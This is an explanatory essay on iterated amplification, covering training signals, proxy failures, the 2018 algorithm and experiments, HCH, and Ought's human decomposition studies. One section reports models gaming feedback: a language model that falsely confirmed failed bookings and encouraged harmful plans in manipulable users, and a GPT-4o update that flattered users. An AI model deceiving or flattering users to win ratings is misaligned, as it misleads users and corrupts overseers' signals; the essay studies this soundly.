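# Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts: Decomposition and the Incentives It Creates

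## The problem of training on tasks people cannot judge

Iterated amplification trains an AI system on questions that no single person can answer or reliably grade. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current system answer those, and the person combines their answers. The system learns to produce the combined answer in a single step. The next round starts with a slightly stronger system, so the person and the copies can handle slightly harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the method and reports experiments on small artificial problems.

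Machine learning has very good methods for learning from a training signal but relatively few for getting one. A training signal is information about how well a system is doing, which the system uses to improve. Examples are the label "cat" on a photograph and the points in a video game. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), points out that the signal has to come from somewhere, though theory usually takes it as given. A system cannot learn a task without a signal, and it may learn something nobody wanted if the signal is wrong.

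### Where the signal comes from

Supervised learning needs a set of questions paired with correct answers. Developers adjust the system until its answers match, and hope it also does well on questions outside the set. In imitation learning, the correct answer is whatever an expert did in that situation, so the system learns to do what the expert would have done.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, its actions are scored with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This does not require anyone to supply the right answers. With a chatbot, people can rate the model's responses to a prompt, and developers update the model towards the ones with higher ratings. People cannot rate millions of responses by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. In an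 early version, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people only had to say which of two behaviours was better, and the algorithm inferred what they wanted from their choices.

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by who or what can produce the signal. Sometimes a short program can do it, by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. They call this an algorithmic signal. More often a person has to supply it, by labelling images, steering a robot by remote control or judging the system's attempts. And some tasks are "beyond human scale": a person can neither perform them nor take in enough of what is going on to judge an attempt. Setting economic policy is one of their examples, and managing the security of a large computer network is another. Their paper gives an example for each combination of signal and type of learning:

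| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018, most practical work fell into two of these cells, image classification and game playing. Researchers had begun to explore reinforcement learning from human judgement. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the tasks in the right-hand column.

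Suppose a city has two designs for a transit system and wants to know which is better. Developers could train a model to copy human verdicts, but those may be far from the best possible. They could instead train it on how past transit systems turned out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. A person can, however, ask smaller questions, such as which design costs more, which is more useful to riders, and what might go wrong with either. Weighing the answers still requires value judgements, for instance about which risks are worth taking. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these value judgements along with the competence, because the combined answers it trains on contain both.

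### What goes wrong with proxies

When developers cannot measure what they care about, they usually settle for a proxy, which is something easy to measure that tends to go along with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so the reward might instead depend on whether any dirt is visible. A robot could then score well by hiding the mess under the rug.

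Such failures fall under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Ordinarily, a robot that uses more bleach has cleaned more, but one rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The correlation held among robots that were trying to clean, but training reinforces any behavior that scores highly, including behavior that cleans nothing.

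User satisfaction is a more tempting proxy than bleach, and a more dangerous one, because the system can talk to the person doing the measuring. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that a system trained hard for user satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate its users into giving high ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues later produced this behaviour on a small scale in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had a safety-trained language model talk to simulated users, and after each round they trained it towards conversations that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down.

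In one of their set-ups, the user wants to book something, such as a flight, and the model has a booking tool that always fails, which the user cannot see. If the model admits the error, the user tends to give a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by questioning whether to visit New York in bad weather, and sometimes it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. Nobody had asked the model to do any of this, but false confirmations scored better than admitting the error.

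One can say that the training gave the model an incentive to lie without assuming anything about what the model wants. Here, a model has an incentive to do something if the training objective would score it higher for doing so, whether or not the model knows this.

The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback does not represent real feedback in every setting. This matters less in the booking case, because even a clever user cannot see what the tool did. When the problem is that users are gullible, most real users would presumably give better feedback than the simulated ones. So the researchers also ran a therapy-style chat in which only 2% of users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else.

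A messier example comes from a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI judged that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made things worse. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in a small trial liked it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault that such ratings had probably helped cause.

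### Learning from one's own search

The loop inside iterated amplification has worked best in board games, where the rules determine who won and a player cannot win by persuading a judge. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls its version Expert Iteration and tests it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board. A neural network picks moves quickly, while a much slower tree search plays out thousands of continuations before picking one. The network learns to copy the search, and the search uses the network to decide which continuations to explore, so each improves the other. After copying a plain search, one that used no network, the network played about as well as that search and won 87 of 162 games against it. Putting the network inside the search produced a player that beat the plain search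 in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but a plain search given twice as many simulations won only 56%.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a loop of the same kind in AlphaZero. It began with random play, knew only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours; in a hundred games it never lost to Stockfish, a champion chess program. For each position AlphaZero's network gives a set of move probabilities p and a forecast v of the final result. Training lowers the quantity

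(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where π is the set of move probabilities that the search arrived at, z is the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. So the network has two things to learn from. The program's own search supplies π. The rules of the game supply z.

Iterated amplification keeps the loop but removes z, the external signal of who won. A person working with several copies of the learner replaces the tree search. The way the person splits questions and combines answers implicitly defines a good answer. According to OpenAI's announcement, Expert Iteration reinforces an existing signal, while amplification builds one from scratch out of pieces small enough for a person to handle. For example, defending a whole computer network may be too hard for anyone, but a person can decide whether one line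 in a log file looks suspicious.

Giving up the outside rule would be a pure loss in Go, but for most tasks the only outside rule available is a proxy, and the loop will learn a bad rule as readily as a good one. In preliminary runs, Williams and colleagues replaced their training method with a variant of Expert Iteration and got similar results. They attributed the manipulation to imperfect feedback and expected better optimisers to make the manipulation more effective.

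### From approval to amplification

Christiano had much of the idea before AlphaZero existed. His essay *Approval directed agents* imagines a machine, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh, who supplies the training signal. Arthur always takes the action he expects Hugh would rate most highly after long thought. He therefore does only what looks good to both of them, so his decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two can make. For Arthur to become very capable, Hugh must improve too, and Christiano suggested, among other things, that Arthur could help Hugh rate actions. In December 2014 he developed this into "approval-directed bootstrapping", in which a weak agent that thinks for a long time oversees a slightly smarter one, which can then help oversee the next. In his later essay collection *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano lists bootstrapping among the basic intuitions behind the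 method and adds that these intuitions may matter more than the method itself.

Christiano made the link to games in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, chose each move with 1,600 steps of search and trained its network to predict the choice without the search. Christiano proposed doing the same with a general question-answering system, which could break a question into pieces and answer each piece separately. He was as concerned with safety as with strength. He thought tree search in pursuit of some simple goal in the real world would not keep a system's aims in line with people's, but letting the system think for longer might, provided its aims were close enough to begin with. The 2018 paper turned the proposal into a working training procedure, with a short program standing in for the person.

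A reader of the 2017 essay pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network from drifting away from reality altogether, and that amplification has no such check. Another commenter added that even games between players who move at random have a winner, so the training loop always gets some information from outside. In amplification, no game result corrects a learner that gives bad answers to subquestions. One reply accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification and more likely to be stable. Amplification therefore depends on the person and the copies being better together than one copy alone, and on their mistakes not accumulating from round to round.

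Christiano and colleagues were less worried about incentives. They argued that copies of a learner should be easier to coordinate than a team of people, since each copy trains only to solve the problem in front of it and nobody has to manage politics or conflicting preferences. That is plausible for their experiments, where the learner only predicted the amplified system's output. But they also suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the learner to maximise it. The learner would then be in a similar position to the booking assistant, with a score that depends on what its judge can see and believe. A judge helped by many copies of the learner should be harder to fool than a user giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. How much harder depends on whether amplification gives a good training signal, and on whether that signal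 rewards the learner for informing its overseer, misleading it, or changing what it will approve of.

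## How iterated amplification trains a learner

The 2018 algorithm uses an expert, H, and two neural networks. The expert splits questions into subquestions and combines the answers. The first network, the learner X, begins by answering at random and should eventually answer hard questions by itself. The second, H', learns to imitate the expert, who would otherwise have to answer millions of questions during training. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the expert working on a question with several copies of the learner, where each copy is another call to the same network. In Amplify^H'(X), H' replaces the expert.

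### Four processes side by side

Four processes run at the same time during training:

1. The program draws a question Q from a distribution D of possible questions, and the expert answers it with the learner's help. The expert asks a subquestion Q₁ and the learner gives an answer A₁. They repeat this for k rounds, where k is a number that the developers fix in advance, and then the expert gives a final answer A. The program stores the exchange as a transcript, τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
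2. H' trains on the stored transcripts. Given the start of a transcript, it has to predict what the expert did next, whether that was a subquestion or the final answer.
3. The program draws many more questions from D, and H' answers them with the learner's help, just as the expert did. The program keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. The learner trains on these pairs. It receives Q and has to produce A in a single pass, with no subquestions. This is the distillation step.

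The expert sees A₁ before asking Q₂, so later subquestions can build on earlier answers. The copies of the learner never communicate with one another, and one can start after another has finished, so the method is usable on problems that a team of people could not work on in parallel.

The first process has to keep running as long as the learner keeps changing. H' predicts how the expert responds to the learner's answers, which go from nonsense to mostly right over the course of training. The expert responds differently to nonsense than to a sensible answer, so old transcripts become poor evidence of how the expert would respond now.

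Still, Christiano and colleagues expected H' to need much less data than the learner, because it only learns to pick subquestions and combine the results. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes another way to save the expert's time. The learner can take the expert's place on a fixed share of questions, or more often when it is confident, and leave the rest to the expert.

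Iterated amplification assumes that the expert can break a piece of a task into smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces unaided. OpenAI illustrates the splitting with the job of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person might divide it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two kinds of attack might interact.

Iterated amplification has the structure of a recursive algorithm, which solves a base case directly and reduces every other case to smaller ones. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) describe it this way in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, using multiplication as an example. Suppose a network can already add. It first learns single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and how to split larger products, so that 8 × 17 becomes 8 × 10 plus 8 × 7. It can then work out 384 × 19 by splitting it into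 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then splitting those again until it reaches products it knows.

An ordinary recursive program keeps splitting a problem until it reaches the base cases, and the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Iterated amplification splits each problem only once. The network solves slightly larger products this way, trains on the results until it can produce them without splitting, and then uses them as the known cases for even larger products. Evans and colleagues describe separate rounds because that is easier to follow. In the 2018 algorithm, the rounds overlap because all four processes run continuously.

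### The loss and its fixed target

The learner trains by ordinary supervised learning. Each question Q comes with some background material C, which Christiano and colleagues call the context. A learner with parameters θ assigns a probability p_θ to each possible answer, and training lowers the quantity

L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(A | Q, C) ], where A = Amplify^H'(X_θ̄)(Q)

Here E is the average over contexts and questions. The loss is small when the learner gives a high probability to the amplified team's answer. It has the same form as the middle term of AlphaZero's loss, −π·log p, with the team's answer in place of π. Nothing in this loss corresponds to the game result z.

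The bar in X_θ̄ marks the copy of the learner that supplies the subanswers, which the program holds fixed while it updates θ. If the program used the newest version of the learner instead, one bad update would immediately worsen the subanswers and therefore the targets, which could lead to another bad update. Christiano and colleagues therefore set the copy's parameters to a Polyak average, which is an average of the learner's recent parameters, here over about 1,000 batches of training data. In early experiments this seemed to make training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a network helps compute its own targets, often uses a similar method called a target network.

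Holding the copy fixed also means that an update to θ can lower the loss only by moving the learner's answer towards A, not by changing the subanswers to make A easier to predict. Whether a learner might gain by shifting its later targets is a separate question about incentives.

### A worked example

One of the 2018 tasks concerns permutations. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 sends each number to one of the eight, possibly itself, so that no two go to the same number. For example, σ could send 1 to 4, 2 to 8, 3 to 6, 4 to 7, 5 to 1, 6 to 3, 7 to 2 and 8 to 5. σ⁵(1) means starting at 1 and applying σ five times, which gives 4, 7, 2, 8 and finally 5, so σ⁵(1) = 5.

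The expert does not count out five steps. It follows a rule that roughly halves the exponent:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 5 is 2 × 2 + 1, the second formula turns σ⁵(x) into σ(σ²(σ²(x))). To find σ⁵(1), the expert asks three subquestions:

| Subquestion | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(1) | Learner | 7 |
| σ²(7) | Learner | 8 |
| σ(8) | Direct lookup in σ | 5 |

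The expert then gives 5 as the final answer, and the learner trains to answer "σ⁵(1)" with "5" in one pass.

The learner must already be able to apply σ twice to any number, but it does not need to know about fifth powers or that 5 splits into 2, 2 and 1. The last subquestion, σ(8), is a primitive question, which the program answers correctly from the permutation without consulting the learner. The expert can answer σ²(x) with two such lookups, so it can teach squares before the learner knows anything.

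The amplified team learns facts about the context only through primitive questions. If the learner wrongly answered that σ²(1) = 2, the expert would next ask for σ²(2), which is 5, and then look up σ(5), which is 1. The final answer would be wrong even though two of the three subanswers were correct, and the learner would then train on "σ⁵(1) = 1" as if it were true.

The learner has to find a general way of computing σ⁵(x) from any permutation it receives. Memorising answers would not help, because the program keeps drawing new permutations at random.

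### Why the target stays ahead

At the start, the learner's answers are random and don't help the expert, so Amplify^H(X) is no better than the expert alone. But the expert alone can answer some questions, such as finding the square or cube of a permutation σ, and the learner learns to answer those. The expert can then use the learner to find fourth to seventh powers, which the learner learns in turn. Each doubling of the exponent adds one level, and five levels cover every power up to σ⁶³.

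Christiano and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the learner and of the amplified team separately at each level. The learner was always somewhat less accurate than the team, as expected of a system that imitates it. The team's accuracy at each level was slightly below the learner's one level down, because the team needs several correct subanswers at once.

This leaves the learner plenty to learn. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it gets squares right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The team needs two correct squares in a row to find σ⁵(x), so it will succeed about 90% of the time. A learner that has never trained on fifth powers and guesses among eight numbers will be right one time in eight. The team does far better, even though it consists only of that same learner, a splitting rule and a lookup.

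On tasks without such a neat rule, the lead may be much smaller, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a small lead is enough. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their work still provides a useful training signal, even though it is a very inefficient use of ten copies. For the same reason, the expert's way of splitting a question can be inefficient as long as it improves the answer.

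Even without an expert, a network can sometimes learn to solve harder problems than its initial training data contained. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. They then had it answer 17-digit problems, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process with 18 digits and so on. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although they had given it correct answers only for problems of up to 16 digits.

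This works because a network that has mastered 16-digit problems already solves many 17-digit ones. That was not reliable enough for multiplication or for finding paths through mazes, where errors built up from round to round until the researchers filtered the network's own answers, for instance by majority vote. Iterated amplification instead builds each new answer from answers to easier problems, so it does not rely on the network happening to generalise to harder ones, but somebody has to supply the rule for combining the easier answers.

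### Choosing the training questions

The learner can only help with subquestions it has learned to answer, so the distribution D must cover both the questions people care about and the subquestions at every level of decomposition.

In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues first chose the number of binary digits in the exponent, from two to six, and then filled in the digits after the leading 1 at random. Squares and cubes therefore make up a fifth of the questions, as do fourth to seventh powers, and so on up to the 32nd to 63rd powers. Halving an exponent removes one binary digit, so every subquestion that is not primitive falls in a group that the learner also practises. Picking the exponent uniformly from 2 to 63 would have been an easy mistake. More than half of the questions would then be for σ³² or higher, and only about 3% would be for a square or a cube, although every other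 answer depends on those.

Real tasks do not come with such a convenient ordering. In the paper's transit example, a few levels of decomposition lead the expert to ask for the interest rate on debt that could fund the project. Someone training a transit planner would not think to include questions about interest rates, but without them the learner's answer to this one might be worthless. Including everything would not solve the problem, because D also determines how the network divides its limited capacity among topics. The paper leaves it to the system's designers to start from the questions they care about and build a suitable D around them. In their own experiments, Christiano and colleagues could write down a suitable D from the outset.

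### Contexts too large for the expert to read

A short question often depends on a lot of material. For example, a person might want to know the largest risks in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. Answering well requires understanding the whole document, but splitting the question may not. The expert can look at small parts of the document as needed and ask subquestions that each depend on less of it, until some depend on only a single fact.

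In the experiments, the context was a set of 8 to 128 facts, such as the edges of a graph or the individual steps of a permutation. Neither the expert nor H' saw the whole set, and H' worked only from the sequence of questions and answers. The learner was given all the facts, which one part of its network read before another part answered questions about them.

Reading the context was most of the work, so the program read each context once and reused the result for every question about it, including subquestions. This made training about ten times as fast. It also means that the learner has access to far more of the material than the expert who supplies its training signal does.

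### What remains after training

Each training example breaks a question into one level of subquestions, which the learner answers directly, so training never builds the full tree of questions and subquestions. After training, the network answers in one pass, and developers no longer need to split questions.

Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in training the network to match only the final answers. People can often break a problem into easier parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than looking at the problem as a whole. The network can instead learn a quite different method, including rules of thumb that take in the whole problem at once. In the permutation task, for example, the network doesn't have to compute σ⁵ by first computing σ².

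The drawback is that the final network doesn't ask subquestions, so nobody can check its answer by reading through them. Developers could recover some of this ability to check answers by keeping the slower amplified version available. Evans and colleagues suggest running it on questions where the fast network is likely to be wrong, which requires the network's confidence to match how often it is right. They compare this to AlphaZero, which still searches during a match although its network could pick a move without searching.

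### HCH, the limit of the process

Suppose the learner copies the amplified team perfectly. After one round of training, it answers like a person working alone. After two rounds, it answers like a person who can consult people working alone, and after three, like a person who can consult people who can consult others. If each person asks ten subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the top contains about 11 billion people, so running it directly is infeasible.

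HCH is what this tree becomes when it has no bottom level: a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. The name is Christiano's and stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the abbreviation contains itself. In the notation used so far, HCH is a fixed point of amplification, meaning a learner X* for which

X* = Amplify^H(X*)

An expert with access to such a learner gives exactly the same answers as the learner would alone, so further training doesn't change the learner.

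As Hubinger points out, training reaches HCH only if the learner becomes a perfect predictor on every possible input. That would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. In the 2018 version, H' would also have to predict the expert perfectly, because the learner trains on answers from Amplify^H'(X).

The expert's splits also have to make questions easier. If the expert passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever the learner says, every possible learner satisfies the equation, and training could settle on any of them. The equation has only one solution if each subquestion is strictly easier than the question it came from and the splitting always ends in questions the expert can answer alone.

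One of the 2018 tasks breaks this rule and still succeeds. To find the first step on the shortest route from x to y in a graph, the expert asks the learner that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking the learner again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It checks that both candidates are next to x and, if they are, asks how far each is from y and takes the closer one. An ordinary recursive program written this way would never finish. The training procedure works because the learner always gives some answer and the random neighbours keep adding new candidates to compare. A split that repeats the original question can therefore be harmless if it also brings in new information that the expert can check.

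Even with perfect splits, the learner may be unable to represent the result. Evans and colleagues note that an exponentially large tree of calls generally cannot be compressed into a single call. A small, simple network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one pass even from correct answers, so it will not learn to do so from its own. But they find some encouragement in AlphaZero, whose network is very strong even though it has not learned perfect play in chess or Go. HCH is therefore best understood as what training pushes the learner toward, and how close the learner gets will vary by task.

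### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five problems, using a short program in place of the human expert. OpenAI said at the time that working with real people would introduce complications and that it planned to do this later. Each problem has a known solution, but the researchers proceeded as if they did not know it.

| Task | Question | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
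|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is σᵏ(x)? | Apply half the steps, then the other half, with one extra step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, when definitions such as x := f(y, z) refer to other variables? | Look up the definition of x, ask for the values of y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
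| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group of points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way from x to a labelled point, then ask for the label of that point's group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Ask for the first step on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

In all five tasks, running the expert's rule as a recursive program is inefficient. In wildcard search, for example, a pattern with six gaps requires 64 lookups. The learner has to find a shortcut that the expert never demonstrates.

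Each task had a size, N, such as the number of elements in the permutation or points in the graph. Training began at N = 8. Whenever the learner matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data, the program raised N a little, up to 64. Half the examples were at the current N and the rest were mostly smaller, so the learner kept practising what it had already learned.

The expert could answer "?" when the subanswers contradicted each other. These cases did not count towards the 85%, since a learner can predict a question mark without understanding the task. Raising the difficulty gradually is common practice outside amplification too. Ordinary supervised learning also needed it to learn these tasks in a reasonable time, and Lee and colleagues found that their self-trained networks could fail badly without a careful schedule.

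For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the true answers, then tested both networks on problems that neither had trained on. A third of these problems were size 8, a third were size 64, and the rest were in between. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps. It was not expected to beat the network trained on the true answers, which had strictly more information, so coming close is a good result.

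Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question, because it has to produce the training targets. Answering one question with Amplify^H'(X) meant calling both networks between 3 and 10 times. The learner then trained on each answer about 10 times before the program discarded it, so producing an answer took about as much computation as learning from it. The researchers ran the two processes on separate machines, and training took no longer in wall-clock time.

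Amplification's greatest saving was in the expert's time. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers for each task, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, hundreds or thousands of times fewer. A person could provide ten thousand or so examples in an ordinary data-collection project, but not tens of millions.

### What the experiments leave untested

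The size of that saving depends on what H' had to learn. The expert in the permutation task follows two formulas. A person comparing transit designs behaves less regularly, and Christiano and colleagues expect that imitating one might require a high-quality language model and far more data. They still think that learning to split questions will usually be easier than learning to answer them directly, since splitting a question with the learner's help is never harder than solving it without that help. That seems right, but it does not establish how large the saving is, and the 2018 figures are not enough to estimate it for human experts.

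A short program also makes the same kind of split every time and does not misread subanswers or get tired, so the experiments could not show how well the method works with a noisy expert.

The researchers used the answer key, although the learner did not. They chose the network's training settings in early runs with supervised learning on correct answers. They could also plot the learner's true accuracy, so they would have seen at once if its answers had started to get worse. Developers could do neither on a task beyond human scale. They could still apply the 85% rule, because it only compares the learner's answers with those of the amplified team. But a learner could pass that test while agreeing with a team that was wrong. In the experiments, the researchers could rule this out because they had the answer key.

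The learner also trained only by predicting the team's answers, so the five tasks give no evidence about how a learner behaves when the amplified team rewards it instead.

Perhaps the largest gap is in the variety of questions. Evans and colleagues, writing when the 2018 paper was still the only one to have put the method into practice, point out that it trained a separate network for each task and that each problem broke down into smaller versions of itself. Finding a shortest path, for example, breaks down into finding shorter ones. Designing a transit plan raises questions about routes, construction costs, landscape and debt, which have little in common. One network would have to answer them all, and a person would have to come up with them, often without being able to see the whole problem.

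## Can people solve hard questions by splitting them?

The 2018 experiments could not show whether people are any good at splitting questions, because a short program did all the splitting. Christiano and colleagues rest the method on an assumption about people: a person can coordinate several copies of the learner so that together they do better than one copy would. For a typical question Q, this means

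quality of Amplify^H(X)(Q) > quality of X(Q)

Nobody can measure how well the team or a single copy does on tasks beyond human scale, so researchers have to test the assumption on easier questions, where someone knows the answer. The team should never have to do worse than a single copy, since the expert can always give one copy the whole question and repeat its answer, but it is uncertain whether the team can do better.

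Any lead the team has over the learner gives the learner something to learn from, but a small lead may not take it very far. The learner copies the team imperfectly, so the lead has to be larger than what is lost in copying. The lead can also shrink. If the first round of training adds ten points to a score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty points. The team has to stay ahead until the learner can answer the questions people care about.

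Ought, a non-profit research group, spent several years testing a stricter version of the assumption with human volunteers. Stuhlmüller, one of its founders, uses the name "factored cognition" for the question of whether people can break complex thinking into small pieces that each make sense alone. The pieces have to be small because training needs many recordings of the expert at work, and ten-minute recordings are much easier to collect than ten-year ones. Without a limit on size the question would also be trivial, because a group can do anything one person can do by having one member do all the work.

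### A transit plan, two levels down

Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two designs for a city's transit system. The first two levels look roughly like this:

| Question | Smaller questions | Value judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Which design is more useful? | Which needs does each serve well or poorly? How many people can it carry, and how many will use it? How fast and reliable will it be? | How to measure benefits and compare them |
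| Which design costs more in total? | What will construction cost? What will maintenance cost over the years? What are the costs other than money, such as disruption and damage to the landscape? How should costs now count against costs later? | How much a cost matters if it falls in the distant future |
| What could go wrong? | Search each design for possible problems, then examine each problem separately | Which risks to accept |

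People make most of the value judgements when they combine the answers, but a few are subquestions of their own. To weigh present costs against future ones, for example, the expert asks about interest rates, what else the city could do with the money, and how much people simply prefer to have things sooner.

The sketch splits some subquestions once more. To estimate the construction cost, someone finds comparable projects, estimates what they cost, and works out how this project differs from them. A stranger could easily look up the cost of another city's tram line, but the comparison is harder to hand off because it takes a good deal of knowledge about both projects to tell which differences matter.

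Christiano and colleagues argue that even a clumsy split can be good enough, because a last copy of the learner can answer the original question using all the subanswers. They expect it to outperform a copy that never saw them. That is reasonable if the subanswers are mostly right, but a confident and badly wrong cost estimate could also lead the last copy to the wrong verdict when it would otherwise have reached the right one.

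The example is also easier than it looks, because both designs already exist. With the routes fixed, one person can study costs and another usefulness without affecting each other's work. A team designing a system from scratch could not divide the work this way, because moving a station to save money changes who can walk to it, how many people use the line and perhaps how much the city can borrow against the fares.

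Nobody ran this decomposition. As evidence that something like it would work, Christiano and colleagues note that human organisations often do far better than individuals. They argue that copies of a learner should be easier to organise than employees, because the copies can work one after another and have no office politics.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay, a game devised by Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems usually require both mathematical insight and code. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this work, took over for the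 next ten minutes, and so on until someone found the answer.

The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four, working for 48 hours in total. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Ought estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. But 15 of the problems never got more than five players, so they had at most 50 minutes of work. Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

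The longest chain had 41 players. They made a lot of progress, but one line of their code was still wrong when the last player finished. There was so much code to understand that none of them could find the mistake in ten minutes. On another problem, players came within one part in a hundred million of the right answer without getting it.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The work went best when an earlier player had left a task that made sense without the rest of the problem. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for instance, someone had worked out that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A player could write that test in ten minutes without knowing what it was for.

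John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, heard a bleaker account from another participant, who said people kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole problem alone. Ought's own write-up is more positive, and includes a problem on which players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

The relay is a harsh test of coordination. Nobody stayed with a problem from start to finish, so every player had to reconstruct the plan before adding to it. In amplification, the expert works on the original question throughout, asks one subquestion at a time and sees every answer.

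The result also did little to settle the debate, because people on both sides had expected it. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who was hopeful about splitting problems, wrote that ten minutes is very little time to explain anything. He thought that on a 45-minute problem, the fifth player might well ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. Wentworth, who thought the whole approach hopeless, was not surprised either.

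### Judging one step of an argument

Ought moved on to problems that people could split into a tree, with each person seeing only one branch. The biggest change, according to Stuhlmüller, was that participants would then split the job of judging whether someone else's answer was right, instead of splitting a task. This suits a learner that the team rewards, whereas splitting the task suits one that imitates the amplified team. Stuhlmüller came to think that developers would probably need reward-based training to keep up with other AI systems.

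*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind, using film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert picked out quotations that undermined the argument.

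Each judge saw only a single step, without the review, and gave a probability that the step held. Some judged whether a smaller claim followed from its quotations, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all the smaller claims were true. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

For comparison, some judges saw the bare claim, and others saw it with quotations but no smaller claims in between. People who saw the bare claim were guessing: made to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. For each version, Ought then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least four in five acceptances correct:

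| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a two-level argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who had each seen only a small part of the argument together rejected 24 of 25 false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. The low number of false claims accepted is encouraging, because that was the error Ought most wanted to avoid.

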